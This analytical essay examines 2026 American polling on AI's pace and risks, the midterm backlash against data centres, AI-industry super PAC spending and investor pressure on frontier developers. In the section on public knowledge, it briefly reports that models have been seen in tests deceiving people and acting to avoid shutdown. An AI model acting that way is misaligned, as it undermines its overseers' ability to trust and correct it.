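Several organisations ran national polls on AI between mid-September and mid-October, after Dario Amodei had called for a slower pace. The 64% figure comes from a poll by AP-NORC, a research centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives more of that poll's results. The London firm Public First polled Americans for Politico, and The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) lists their answers. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) describes the network's poll with YouGov, and Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers the university's own. ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos ran a poll in October, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. Reuters and Ipsos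 ran one in September.

| Poll | Dates and sample | What it asked | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politico/Public First | 13–15 September; 2,064 adults | How great is the risk that AI will destroy humanity? | Almost certain 17%, significant 20%, moderate 26% |
| | | Pause development to reduce risks, or continue? | Pause 48%, continue 31%, don't know 22% |
| CBS News/YouGov | 16–18 September; 2,051 adults | What should happen to AI development? | Most would slow it down, very few would stop it, and most say the US must develop AI faster than China |
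| Reuters/Ipsos | September | Does safe development or staying ahead matter more? | Safe development 73% |
| AP-NORC | 24–28 September; 2,140 adults | Is AI developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow"? | 64%, 27%, 8% |
| | | How important is each goal for the US government? | "Extremely" or "very" important: human control about 80%, competing with China slightly under half |
| Quinnipiac | Released 30 September; adults | How concerned are you that future AI "could potentially threaten human survival"? | Very 38%, somewhat 35%, not so 14%, not at all 11% |
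| | | What should US companies do? | "Stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated" 30%, slow down 47% |
| ABC/Washington Post/Ipsos | 9–13 October; 2,545 adults | How high is the risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI? | High 33% |

Democrats are more worried than Republicans about the pace of AI, but majorities of both told AP-NORC that it was developing too quickly (76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans). In Politico's poll, even people who voted for Trump in 2024 were slightly more likely to want a pause (44%) than to want development to continue (40%).

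### Why the figures differ

In Politico's poll, 63% of people saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, while in ABC's, 33% saw a high risk of extinction. Most of the gap comes from the 26% in Politico's poll who chose "moderate", without whom its total is 37%. The ABC figure probably includes people who chose a stronger answer than "high", because a Czech report on the ABC poll, iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, describes answers about other risks as "high or very high".

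Quinnipiac's 73% is higher still because the question was about concern. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5% may be very concerned about it, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down.

Fewer people agree when a question demands more certainty. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports on a poll of 3,008 registered voters in late May and early June. In it, 27% called human extinction from AI likely, though only 6% ranked AI among their top two issues. At about the same time, YouGov asked Americans about Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that everyone on Earth will die if anybody builds superintelligence, and 22% agreed while 50% disagreed. A person who thinks superintelligence has a one-in-five chance of killing everyone should disagree with that claim, so some of the 50% may still be worried.

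Sampling error can't explain gaps this large. The margin of error was 2.9 percentage points in AP-NORC's poll and 2 points in ABC's, and both used randomly selected panels. Public First polled online, which could shift its results somewhat, but the answer options offered matter more.

Answers to questions about pace also depend on the options offered. Politico let respondents choose only between pausing AI and continuing, so anyone who wanted to slow down had to pick one of those or say they didn't know. Quinnipiac also offered slowing down, which 47% chose, while 30% chose to stop. CBS News found very few people who would stop AI altogether, but Quinnipiac's stop option was easier to accept because it would last only until someone could evaluate the systems' safety.

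Politico's pause option also combined two claims, that AI is already good enough and that development should pause to reduce risks (TRT Haber, *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*). A patient hoping for a new drug might want a pause for safety but disagree that AI is good enough.

The public looks less hostile to AI when a poll offers a middle option. In Quinnipiac's September poll, which 53% said AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives and 34% said the opposite. In March The Washington Times (2026) reported similar figures from NBC News, with 57% of registered voters saying AI's costs outweighed its benefits and 34% the reverse. The survey in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) also let people say AI did equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% chose that answer, while 39% said more harm and only 9% more good. Annenberg Public Policy Center's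 *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* (2026) also offered a middle answer and found much the same, with 42% expecting a negative effect on the country and 17% a positive one. Gallup's and Quinnipiac's figures together suggest that the middle option attracts more people who would otherwise call AI good than people who would call it bad. The comparison is rough, because Quinnipiac asked about daily life and Gallup about AI in general.

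People also judge AI differently depending on what the question is about. In ABC's poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally. *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), a University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, found that 45.4% agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, while 34.9% agreed that it would make life worse. Nearly 70% also agreed that it would have harmful unintended outcomes.

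Campaign groups sometimes commission polls, and their questions can lead people towards an answer. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) reports that 63% of respondents to a September 2025 poll said yes when asked whether AI could soon be used dangerously, "for instance" by developing nuclear weapons or blackmailing users. Someone who had never thought about AI and weapons might say yes because the question suggested the idea.

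Leading wording doesn't always matter, however. In 2023 YouGov worried that it had pushed people towards concern about human extinction by first asking about a proposed pause in AI and mentioning fears of profound risks. It rewrote the question so that respondents no longer had to accept that AI could end humanity, and got almost the same result. In the new version 18% were very concerned, 28% were somewhat concerned and 10% thought it was impossible for AI to end humanity. Concern about AI ranked only fifth among the nine possible causes of extinction in the poll.

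### What happens when a question mentions China

In Politico's poll, more people wanted to pause AI than continue it when they had to choose between reducing risks and gaining benefits. Respondents were split on whether it would be acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind, according to Goddard (2026) in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Many, particularly Trump voters, also wanted to keep a lead over other countries, including China.

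Earlier polls mentioned China and still found large majorities for caution. In September 2023 the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, commissioned YouGov to ask 1,118 Americans about the argument that it would be better for the United States to have superintelligent AI than for China to. According to Vox, the poll phrased the argument five ways, and a majority rejected it each time. In one version, 67% said "we should restrict how powerful AI models can become", even at the risk of American companies falling behind China, and 14% disagreed. In a December 2025 Fox News poll, about 8 in 10 registered voters preferred careful development to manage risks, while 2 in 10 preferred rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China, as Balara (2025) reports in *Voters say go slow on AI development*.

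Fox's careful option mentioned no downside, which may be why it did so well. That can't explain the AI Policy Institute's 2023 result, because its question did mention a downside. But that downside was American companies falling behind, which may worry people less than the whole country falling behind. The institute's poll also came three years earlier, when few Americans had heard politicians describe AI as a race. To measure the effect of mentioning China, a pollster would have to ask two randomly chosen groups the same question, mentioning China to only one of them.

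When Americans rate the AI race separately from other goals, most don't give it a high priority. In AP-NORC's poll, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Slightly under half said the same about competing with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) found in June that 43% considered it extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI, and another 34% considered it somewhat important. Support for leading was much higher among Republicans (54%) than Democrats (34%), and among people over 65 (56%) than those under 30 (26%).

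Most of CBS's respondents want to slow AI down and also develop it faster than China. These wishes are compatible if China slows down too, or if the United States has a big enough lead. Respondents who reason this way should welcome an agreement between the two countries, provided each could check on the other. But respondents may like both answers without having thought about the conflict between them. Senators can quote the answer about China to oppose regulation or the answer about slowing down to support it.

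### How opinion has changed

The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, it rose from 36% to 47% between 2025 and 2026. Birnbaum (2026) reports in *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm them* that the share of people in Quinnipiac's polls who expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose 11 points between April 2025 and March 2026, to 55%.

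The events of summer 2026 seem to have changed people's general opinions of AI very little. Quinnipiac asked its question again in September, after the Hugging Face hack and Amodei's essay, and got 53%. Most Americans already thought AI was advancing too fast before its developers said so. YouGov found 71% saying this in early May and 65% three weeks later, which is close to AP-NORC's 64% in September.

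Opinions on specific issues have changed more. The share of Americans who opposed a data centre near their home rose by 12 points in four months, to 61%, while their views of AI as a whole stayed the same, according to Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply* (2026). Concern about extinction has probably grown too. In 2023, 46% told YouGov they were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Quinnipiac's 73% came from a question about a threat to human survival, which is easier to agree with, so the true increase is probably smaller than 27 points.

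### Other countries

Americans have unusually little trust in their government to regulate AI. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual report from Stanford University's institute for AI (Stanford HAI), includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries from spring 2025. In that survey, 31% of Americans trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly, the lowest share of any country. The global average was 54%, and in Singapore it was 81%.

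Across all 30 countries, 59% of people said products and services that use AI had more benefits than drawbacks, although 52% said these products made them nervous. People in China and Indonesia were the most excited, and fewer than half of them were nervous. North Americans and Europeans were generally less excited and more nervous.

Public enthusiasm might therefore encourage developers more in China than in the United States, but Ipsos asked about products such as chatbots and translation apps. People in China who like these products may have no opinion on whether anyone should build superintelligence. The Chinese government also faces less pressure from public opinion than an elected government does.

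Wording affects international comparisons too. Another survey, by Ipsos and Google, asked people worldwide whether it was more important to advance science, medicine and other fields through AI or to protect industries through regulation; 58% chose the first and 41% the second. Neither option mentioned safety, so someone who wants strict tests on powerful models but doesn't want to protect taxi firms from self-driving cars would have to choose the first.

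### What people know about AI

About 70% of Americans told Gallup that they were somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI. In autumn 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, commissioned a survey of 2,000 adults that tested this kind of knowledge. Its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), found that only 24% correctly answered at least 12 of 16 questions about what AI could do at the time.

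Most people knew that AI could recommend films and translate text. Just under half knew that AI systems could deceive people, and even fewer knew that they could act to avoid being shut down. People who thought AI couldn't do these things were wrong, since researchers have seen models do both in tests. Other answers are harder to mark, such as the answer that AI couldn't feel genuine emotions. The institute counted this as correct, but it depends on what a feeling is, which no test can settle.

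Many Americans probably also overestimate China's position in AI. In Pew's survey, 36% said China was more advanced than the United States in developing AI, and only 12% said the reverse. Another 18% thought the two were level, and 33% weren't sure. If "more advanced" means having the most capable models, the 36% are wrong, because American companies build them. But the question didn't specify, and some respondents might have been thinking of factory robots or face recognition.

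Pew found that Democrats were more likely than Republicans to say China was ahead (43% against 30%), but less likely to think American leadership very important. Whether people want the United States to lead seems to depend more on their politics than on which country they think is ahead.

In YouGov's June 2026 poll, 43% of Americans said AI was worse than humans at thinking and reasoning, 21% said it was about the same and 17% said it was better. The question has no single right answer, since someone who has seen AI solve research-level mathematics could reasonably call it better, and a scientist who has watched it fail at open-ended research could call it worse. Gallup asked about particular tasks, so researchers could check those beliefs one task at a time. In 2026, Americans still thought AI did worse than people at every task Gallup had also covered in 2023, but fewer said so of driving,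 medical advice and financial advice.

Americans generally expect AI to progress more slowly than experts do. Stanford HAI describes surveys in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked both groups the same questions. The groups' forecasts of AI's abilities agreed only 9% of the time. When they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. Experts expected AI's accuracy on FrontierMath in 2030 to be 25 points higher than the public did, so the public's forecast was at most 75%. GPT-6 Astra had passed 75% on the hardest problems by September 2026, so the public underestimated AI on at least that test.

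According to the Future of Life Institute's report, few people thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, even though they had just read that many AI researchers thought this could happen within months or even weeks. Experts disagree about how fast AI could improve itself, so the public's doubts aren't a misconception.

Those doubts make it harder to blame the public for a race to AGI, because voters who expect gradual change have little reason to think being first would be decisive.

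Forecasts about extinction and jobs are both disputed. In Gallup's survey, 79% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs within ten years. In a 2024 Pew survey cited by Stanford HAI, 64% of the public expected fewer jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 39% of AI experts. The experts may know more, but they also work in the field, which may give them more reason to be optimistic. The view that AI is developing too fast is a judgement about how much risk to accept rather than a forecast, and someone with perfect information could still hold it.

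### Whether ignorance makes people want speed

If misunderstanding creates demand for speed, people who know less about AI should want faster development. The Future of Life Institute's survey provides some evidence that they do. Of the people who scored high on knowledge of AI, 71%, compared with 45% of low scorers, thought developers should never build expert-level AI, or should build it only after confirming that they could control it and make it safe. Low scorers were also more likely than others to trust technology companies to decide how to develop AI.

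This may be weaker evidence about the effect of knowledge than it seems. The test included questions about whether AI could deceive people or resist shutdown, so people who were already afraid of AI had a better chance of answering those correctly. Low scorers' answers are also hard to reconcile. An immediate pause was the second most popular policy among them, yet 39% supported unrestricted development. Some may have agreed with whatever policy they were asked about.

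People who work in AI (52%) and people who said they had advanced or expert knowledge of it (46%) were among the most likely to support its unrestricted development. Some of them may be defending their jobs or may have seen AI's benefits first-hand. Whatever the reason, more experience of AI wouldn't necessarily make people more cautious about it.

### Is the public a source of pressure for speed?

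When asked directly, most Americans say they want AI to develop more slowly and under more control. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9% opposed it. In ABC's poll, two-thirds of respondents, and 54% of Republicans, said the federal government wasn't doing enough to regulate AI. These independent polls are consistent with the Future of Life Institute's finding a year earlier that almost three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development.

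A minority does want AI to move fast, and some of these people are politically influential. Only 30% of ABC's respondents approved of how Trump was handling AI, but 80% of Republicans who identify with his MAGA movement did. A president who listens mainly to those voters might be encouraged to oppose a slowdown. The wish to stay ahead of China is more widespread, and officials can use it to defend policies that most people would otherwise reject.

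People's hopes for AI could also make them tolerate fast development. In Annenberg's spring survey, 57% expected AI to benefit medical research. The Future of Life Institute found that 83% considered curing diseases a good reason to build expert-level AI. Most of the public seems to hold these hopes and still want developers to be careful, which is evidence against the view that people support regulation only because they haven't heard about AI's benefits.

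Three-quarters of respondents to a Quinnipiac poll said they had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. Yet according to TRT Haber, Politico's pollster found that about half thought these leaders sincerely believed their own warnings that AI could destroy humanity, while 26% agreed with critics who dismiss the warnings as marketing.

AI Now and O'Sullivan worry that people who consider AGI inevitable will stop objecting to it. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 75% of respondents expected someone to develop expert-level AI, and half of all respondents expected this to happen with minimal safeguards. The high scorers were the most likely to expect expert-level AI and also the most likely to want strict conditions. Believing that AI is coming hasn't stopped them from having opinions about it, but it might discourage them from acting on those opinions.

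The public adds to the pressure for speed mostly through what it buys and uses. In March 2026, 51% of Americans said they had used AI to research topics that interested them, up from 37% a year earlier (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026). Many of them don't trust it much. In the 2025 survey, half of respondents thought they could trust AI's information only some of the time, and another quarter hardly ever (Quinnipiac University Poll, 2025). A student who thinks AI is moving too fast may still subscribe to the newest model because it writes better code, and correcting her beliefs about AGI wouldn't change that.

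## Whether voters have changed the pace

People can also vote for candidates who promise to restrain AI companies, and many Americans did something like this on 3 November 2026. Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 54 seats in the Senate and 228 in the House, according to The American Conservative's *Dems Score Stunning Midterm Wins*. Many of them had campaigned against data centres, which house the computers that train and run AI models, and dozens of towns voted to restrict new ones. So far these votes have changed what politicians promise much more than how fast developers work.

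### What voters said

In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters thought AI would do society more harm than good (reported by Bloomberg, republished by NDTV Profit). In ABC's October poll, 57% had called AI bad for society. The higher figure may not mean that opinion changed, since midterm voters differ from other adults.

Many news reports also said that 56% of voters in the same exit poll called AI and data centres a "crucial" or "major" factor in their vote. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% said data centres were crucial to their vote for Congress and 33% said they were a major factor. The question seems to have been about AI data centres only, though some outlets, such as Engadget, reported it as "AI and data centers". The 56% could therefore include voters who were angry about their electricity bills and had no opinion on superintelligence. CBS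 News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) gives a similar figure, but American television networks usually share an exit poll, so this probably isn't independent confirmation.

A voter can also name several factors as "major". In the separate AP Voter Poll, about a quarter of voters called data centres crucial, but many more considered government corruption or the cost of living highly important, according to Associated Press' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections*. When NBC asked in October for the single most important issue facing the country, only 3% chose AI data centres. But Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that nobody would have chosen them in 2024, and that voters who put the cost of living first may have been thinking of data centres' effect on electricity prices.

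Reports disagree on how many local measures there were:

- Stanciuc (2026), in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes*, and several others counted 41, with one win for the industry.
- Engadget's *Americans overwhelmingly voted against data centers in the midterms* used a tracker that listed 45. Early the next morning, 33 had passed, six were heading that way, one had failed and five had no results.
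- Redbud Consulting, a polling firm, found 47 in 44 municipalities. Voters had approved restrictions in 44 of the 45 that had finished counting, according to the Associated Press.

Redbud's count is the most complete. Bloomberg's figure of 43 is for cities rather than measures, and is roughly consistent with Redbud's. The totals depend on what counts as a data centre measure, since at least one list includes a Kansas ban on a type of battery storage. In most counts, the industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, a town of under a thousand people that voted against requiring public hearings on large industrial projects.

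Many of the margins were wide. In Alhambra, California, 82% of voters backed a ban on data centres, according to Truthout's *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser* (2026). But people who oppose data centres mostly have local reasons. The Conversation's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* describes an August survey of 1,000 adults, 65% of whom opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% mentioned the environment, 15% their quality of life and 10% utility bills. Only 13% expressed distrust of AI or the industry. Voters who ban a data centre to protect their water may not object if the same computers are installed two counties away.

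### Whether data centres decided races

In Ohio's Senate race, the Democrat Sherrod Brown called his Republican opponent, Jon Husted, "the face of data centers" and beat him 50% to 45.1%, according to Fox 2 Detroit's *How data centers lost in the midterm elections* (2026). A memo from the Republicans' Senate campaign committee had described data centres as "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck".

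Nationally, opponents of data centres preferred the Democratic House candidate by 48% to 25% in the August survey. They still leaned Democratic after the researchers allowed for party, ideology and demographics. But a single survey can't establish whether the opposition or the voting preference came first. Some people may have chosen a Democratic candidate and then adopted her view of data centres.

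Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who didn't, according to figures Reason cites. Reason suggests that Republicans had also turned against data centres, so attacking the centres no longer set a Democrat apart. Campaigns may also have used the issue most in seats that were hard to win. Democrats had other advantages. President Trump's approval rating was 38%, and 39% of voters named the economy as their top concern, according to The Blaze's *Early exit polling shows very unhappy voters* (2026).

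There is better evidence that voters influenced candidates before election day. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, called his state the "epicenter of AI development" in 2025. In 2026 he said the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres, though it continued to issue some. He then lost to Gina Hinojosa, a Democrat who promised a moratorium. In Wisconsin, the Democrat David Crowley opposed a moratorium until his Republican opponent pressured him, and then supported one. Politicians who fear losing votes over an issue may change their policies even if few voters would have switched.

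The Associated Press had called 34 races for governor. Of the winners, 32 support stronger regulation of data centres or restrictions on them, and 12 support bans or moratoriums.

### Two networks of super PACs

AI industry money went to both sides of the debate over regulation. Public First, which has no link to the polling firm behind Politico's survey, supports stricter rules. Dario Amodei gave it $1 million. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic gave millions more to an associated nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections. Leading the Future, which wants lighter rules, received $25 million each from Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

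Bloomberg reported these results:

| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Spending | More than $63 million, by its own account | At least $54 million |
| Candidates for Congress who won | 10 of 17 (59%) | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races not yet called |

A tracker Stan cites puts AI super PACs' spending at only $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. The networks' totals probably include other spending, such as the more than $2 million Leading the Future spent on ads for Byron Donalds, who won the race for governor of Florida.

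Both networks claimed success. Leading the Future won more often, but many of its candidates were in safe seats. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) uses Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, to explain how a high win rate can mislead. Fairshake boasted of winning about 92% of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. Any group can win most of its races by giving small sums to candidates who would have won anyway.

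Most of the candidates Leading the Future backed in competitive races lost, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For 'Leading The Future'*. Its largest spending in a competitive general election was between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, for Darline Graham, a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. She lost to an opponent who nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

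Brad Carson, Public First's co-founder, called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts", but that overstates AI's role. Most Republicans backed by either network in close races lost, and Democrats also won Senate seats in Texas and Kansas. According to *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms* (Yglesias, 2026), the country voted about four points more Democratic than public information had suggested. Graham might have lost even without any argument over data centres, and some of Public First's Democrats might have won without its help.

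What the winners do in office will matter more. Public First helped elect Scott Wiener and Manny Rutinel to the House, and both have experience designing state AI laws, in California and Colorado. Leading the Future may get less from its winners. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the candidates it helped most, wants federal guardrails for AI, and Donalds publicly supported state regulations that the group's donors oppose.

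### The Bores primary

The networks' most expensive contest was the June Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district. Alex Bores, a state assembly member, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. He finished second to Micah Lasher.

Leading the Future showed other politicians that it would spend heavily against someone who regulated AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of the industry, said the aim was to intimidate lawmakers into keeping quiet about AI safety. Lasher also campaigned on AI safety, so voters had not rejected regulation. Money did not clearly decide the race either, because the side that spent almost twice as much lost.

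The victory caused trouble for Leading the Future inside OpenAI. Greg Brockman, the company's president, had given the network $25 million and planned to give the same again. After the primary, OpenAI employees objected so strongly that he dropped the second donation. In October Ron Conway, the network's only named Democratic donor, also distanced himself from it and said he wouldn't give again. That month Sam Altman said AI money in politics was clearly not working.

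Both networks became more cautious after the primaries. In late October, Sledge calculated that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a watchdog group, told him that the companies had underestimated how much the public hated data centres and feared AI. The networks may also have wanted goodwill from future members of Congress, which is easier to gain by donating to candidates who are sure to win. In Brockman's case, the pressure came from his own colleagues and affected a political donation rather than the pace of OpenAI's research.

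### What the law requires

The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026), so it wasn't in force during any of the pauses of 2026. New York had settled the act's terms by April, before the midterms, so the election can't have produced it.

No binding federal law limits how fast frontier developers may go, and neither does the voluntary White House Accord of 29 September. The accord came five weeks before the election, and Trump may have hoped it would reassure voters. But it also followed the summer's hacks and Amodei's call for a slower pace, so pressure from voters doesn't fully explain it.

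Democrats have promised more once they control Congress. Senator Ed Markey said technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas" they would receive. Most of the proposals under discussion in mid-November were older bills, according to Edwards (2026), in *How Democrats could unleash sweeping data center crackdown*:

- Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had introduced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centres. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House energy committee, also supported a moratorium.
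- The GRID Act, which has support in both parties, would stop new data centres that need at least 20 megawatts from connecting to the grid.
- The GRID Savings Act would make data centres that need at least 150 megawatts pay the grid costs they cause.

A moratorium or the GRID Act could limit the supply of computing power, while the GRID Savings Act would only make it more expensive. None of the three would directly require a developer to test a model for longer. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat whom Public First supported, has promised to demand federal transparency and technical standards for generative AI, which is closer to such a requirement.

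Any of these bills would need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. With 54 seats, Democrats would need at least six Republicans to vote with them. Opponents of regulation therefore need far fewer votes than its supporters do, and Leading the Future may still get what it wants by helping to block bills. Its own plan for a federal law that overrides state laws faces the same obstacles.

### Limits on computing power

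Voters have more power over data centres than over AI models, because a town can refuse permission for a building. Fewer data centres would leave developers with less computing power. A company without enough computing power would have to choose between training its next model and serving its existing customers.

Local bans on data centers have done little to slow construction so far. Towns and counties had passed more than 300 bans, but these had delayed only three projects, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI data centers comprehensively defeated at US midterm elections*. The three would have used 2.3 gigawatts of power, about 6% of the 38 gigawatts developers expected to bring into use by 2027. Truthout counts over 500 bans and moratoriums before the election, but the higher count doesn't mean that more projects stopped, because a ban has no immediate effect in a town where nobody planned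 to build.

State governments could do more, because a developer can't avoid their rules by moving to the next town. Texas is on course to become the world's largest data centre market by 2030, according to the property firm JLL. Hinojosa has promised a moratorium there, and Ohio's new governor, Amy Acton, has pledged to block projects that don't meet certain standards. Morgan Stanley expects that new state rules could divide the country into places that welcome data centres and places that don't.

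Developers may be able to overcome much of the opposition without slowing down. On 5 November, two days after the election, OpenAI promised to pay the full cost of the electricity and infrastructure its data centres need, and announced new environmental protections. These commitments address complaints about bills and water. If they satisfy enough residents, OpenAI will pay more for its computing power but can keep training models as quickly as before.

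The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues suggests that even an effective limit on chips might not make developers more careful. A developer with fewer chips would still want to beat its rivals, and could decide to cut the computing power it uses for safety research.

### Customers want the products

The launch of ChatGPT in 2022 set off worldwide demand for chatbots and similar products, and data centres are expanding to meet it. By August 2026, Oracle, Meta, Google, Amazon and Microsoft planned to spend more than $700 billion on American data centres, according to the Associated Press article *Data center controversies have transformed midterms* (2026).

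The same person may want to use AI and also want data centres banned. FiftyPlusOne's *Americans want AI for work, but oppose data centers near home* compares poll questions about data centres "in your area", "in your community" and "within 10 miles of your home". It finds that support falls as the data centres get closer, which suggests that many people want them built somewhere else.

People can use AI and vote to restrain it without contradicting themselves. A customer who cancels her subscription loses a useful tool and has almost no effect on OpenAI. A law would apply to everyone, so she might reasonably support one and keep her subscription until it passes.

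Developers nevertheless feel pressure from customers sooner than pressure from voters. Customers pay every month and can switch to a newer model in minutes, as Anthropic's dependence on recent models shows. Voters choose a Congress every two years and then have to wait for it to pass a law. Many customers are businesses, which don't vote but will buy whatever saves them money. A developer that waits therefore loses sales at once and may never benefit from the public's approval.

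### How much voters have slowed developers

The clearest slowdowns of 2026, the pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic, followed incidents involving the companies' own models and came before the midterms. Voters may still have contributed indirectly, because both companies had reason to fear the kind of public backlash that Anthropic described to its investors. But nobody can say how much that fear lengthened either pause.

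Voters deserve more of the credit for stalled data centre projects, though some opponents use lawsuits and local hearings rather than ballots. The delays are small compared with what developers are still building, and no evidence connects them to the postponement of a particular model. Voters also deserve much of the credit for OpenAI's promises of 5 November, which came too soon after the results to be a coincidence. Those promises set no limit on how fast the company trains models.

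Voters could have more influence in 2027, when the new governors and Congress will be in office. If Texas stops approving data centres, developers could look to Wyoming or Louisiana, where voters object less to having one nearby. Developers would lose time only if they couldn't find enough power and land elsewhere. Trump wants the industry to move faster, but he has threatened to penalize American companies that build data centres abroad. If he did so while several large states refused permits, he could slow the industry down.

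## What investors believe and what their money rewards

Sixteen days after the midterm elections, Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq. Investors had paid $83 a share, more than the $70 to $78 the company first proposed. The offering and a private share sale together raised over $107 billion, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026). The prospectus warned buyers about existential risks to humanity. Some may have expected Anthropic to build AGI first and earn trillions from it, but investors who don't expect that can still fund the race.

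### How money creates pressure

A developer that sells shares to pay for its next model gets a better price if it is growing. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* describes a May 2026 deal in which Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion. Anthropic gave up about 7% of the company in that deal, and at half the valuation it would have given up about twice as much for the same money. If a developer delays a model and its growth slows just before a funding round, its existing owners can lose a great deal.

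This pressure is strongest on companies with no other income. According to Mint's *America's new chip controls will hit China's AI industry hard*, smaller Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Moonshot are unprofitable and have to keep releasing new models to raise money. Tencent can rely on its other businesses. Its president has said that new American chip restrictions will slow the training of its models. A similar delay could put a smaller company out of business.

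Developers also commit to spending before they have the revenue to pay for it. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $120.5 billion to SpaceXAI, a rival developer that also rents out computing power. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* puts the bill at about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is available, which Anthropic expected in December 2026. That is more than half of the company's average monthly revenue in the third quarter, when it took in $16.8 billion in total. Anthropic owes much of its rent on chips whether or not it uses them, so if it postpones a model, it loses sales but saves very little.

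People at AI companies also hold much of their wealth in shares. Amodei and his six co-founders own about 10% of Anthropic, a stake worth nearly $150 billion at the offering price. If a delay cut the share price by a tenth, they would lose about $15 billion on paper. Employees who hold options and restricted shares would lose too. But people who will be rich either way may not care much about the difference. Over a thousand employees of frontier developers signed the July letter asking for tools to slow AI research down.

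Investors also fear being left out. An investor who thinks one developer will win most of the market, but doesn't know which, can buy a stake in several. Google builds its own frontier models and Microsoft has long been OpenAI's partner, yet both bought Anthropic shares in the private sale. Spreading money this way protects the investor but gives more developers enough money to keep racing. Five chip companies, including Nvidia and TSMC, bought shares in the same sale. They have a further reason to invest, because Anthropic will spend much of its money on chips they make or help to make.

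Professional investors may buy AI shares even if they think the shares are overpriced, because clients compare fund managers with the market. A manager who owns no AI shares may lose clients if the shares rise. If she owns them and they fall, most of her competitors will lose money too. In Bank of America's November 2025 survey of fund managers, more of them thought companies were investing too much than too little, for the first time in about 20 years. The boom continued, and a year later an analyst told The Korea Times that some of the demand for Anthropic's shares might simply come from investors who didn't want to miss out.

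Since shareholders can't outvote Anthropic's founders, they influence the company mainly through what they will pay for its shares. A low price matters because the company will need more money for computing power.

### The windfall belief

Some investors expect the first developer to reach AGI to capture roughly the whole value of office work, about $9 trillion a year in the United States and $30 trillion worldwide. Graylin (2026) describes this belief in *The AGI Windfall Mirage* in order to argue against it. He says many heads of AI companies and their investors hold it, but most of them discuss it only in private.

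Graylin's best public evidence is the prospectus of SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI. SpaceX estimated that its products could compete for $28.5 trillion of spending, about 80% of it in a category called "Enterprise Application". The world spends only $5 trillion to $6 trillion on information technology and software, so Graylin infers that SpaceX was counting the wages of people whom AI would replace. He may be right, but SpaceX doesn't necessarily expect to capture that whole market.

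The windfall will arrive only if AGI can do most office work and employers pay its developer nearly as much as they save in wages. They will pay that much only if no rival sells a similar system for less. Suppose an AI replaces an employee who costs $100,000 a year. Its developer might charge $90,000 while it has no competitor. Once a second developer offers a similar system, the two will undercut each other until the price is close to the cost of running it. Employers, or their customers, will then keep most of the savings.

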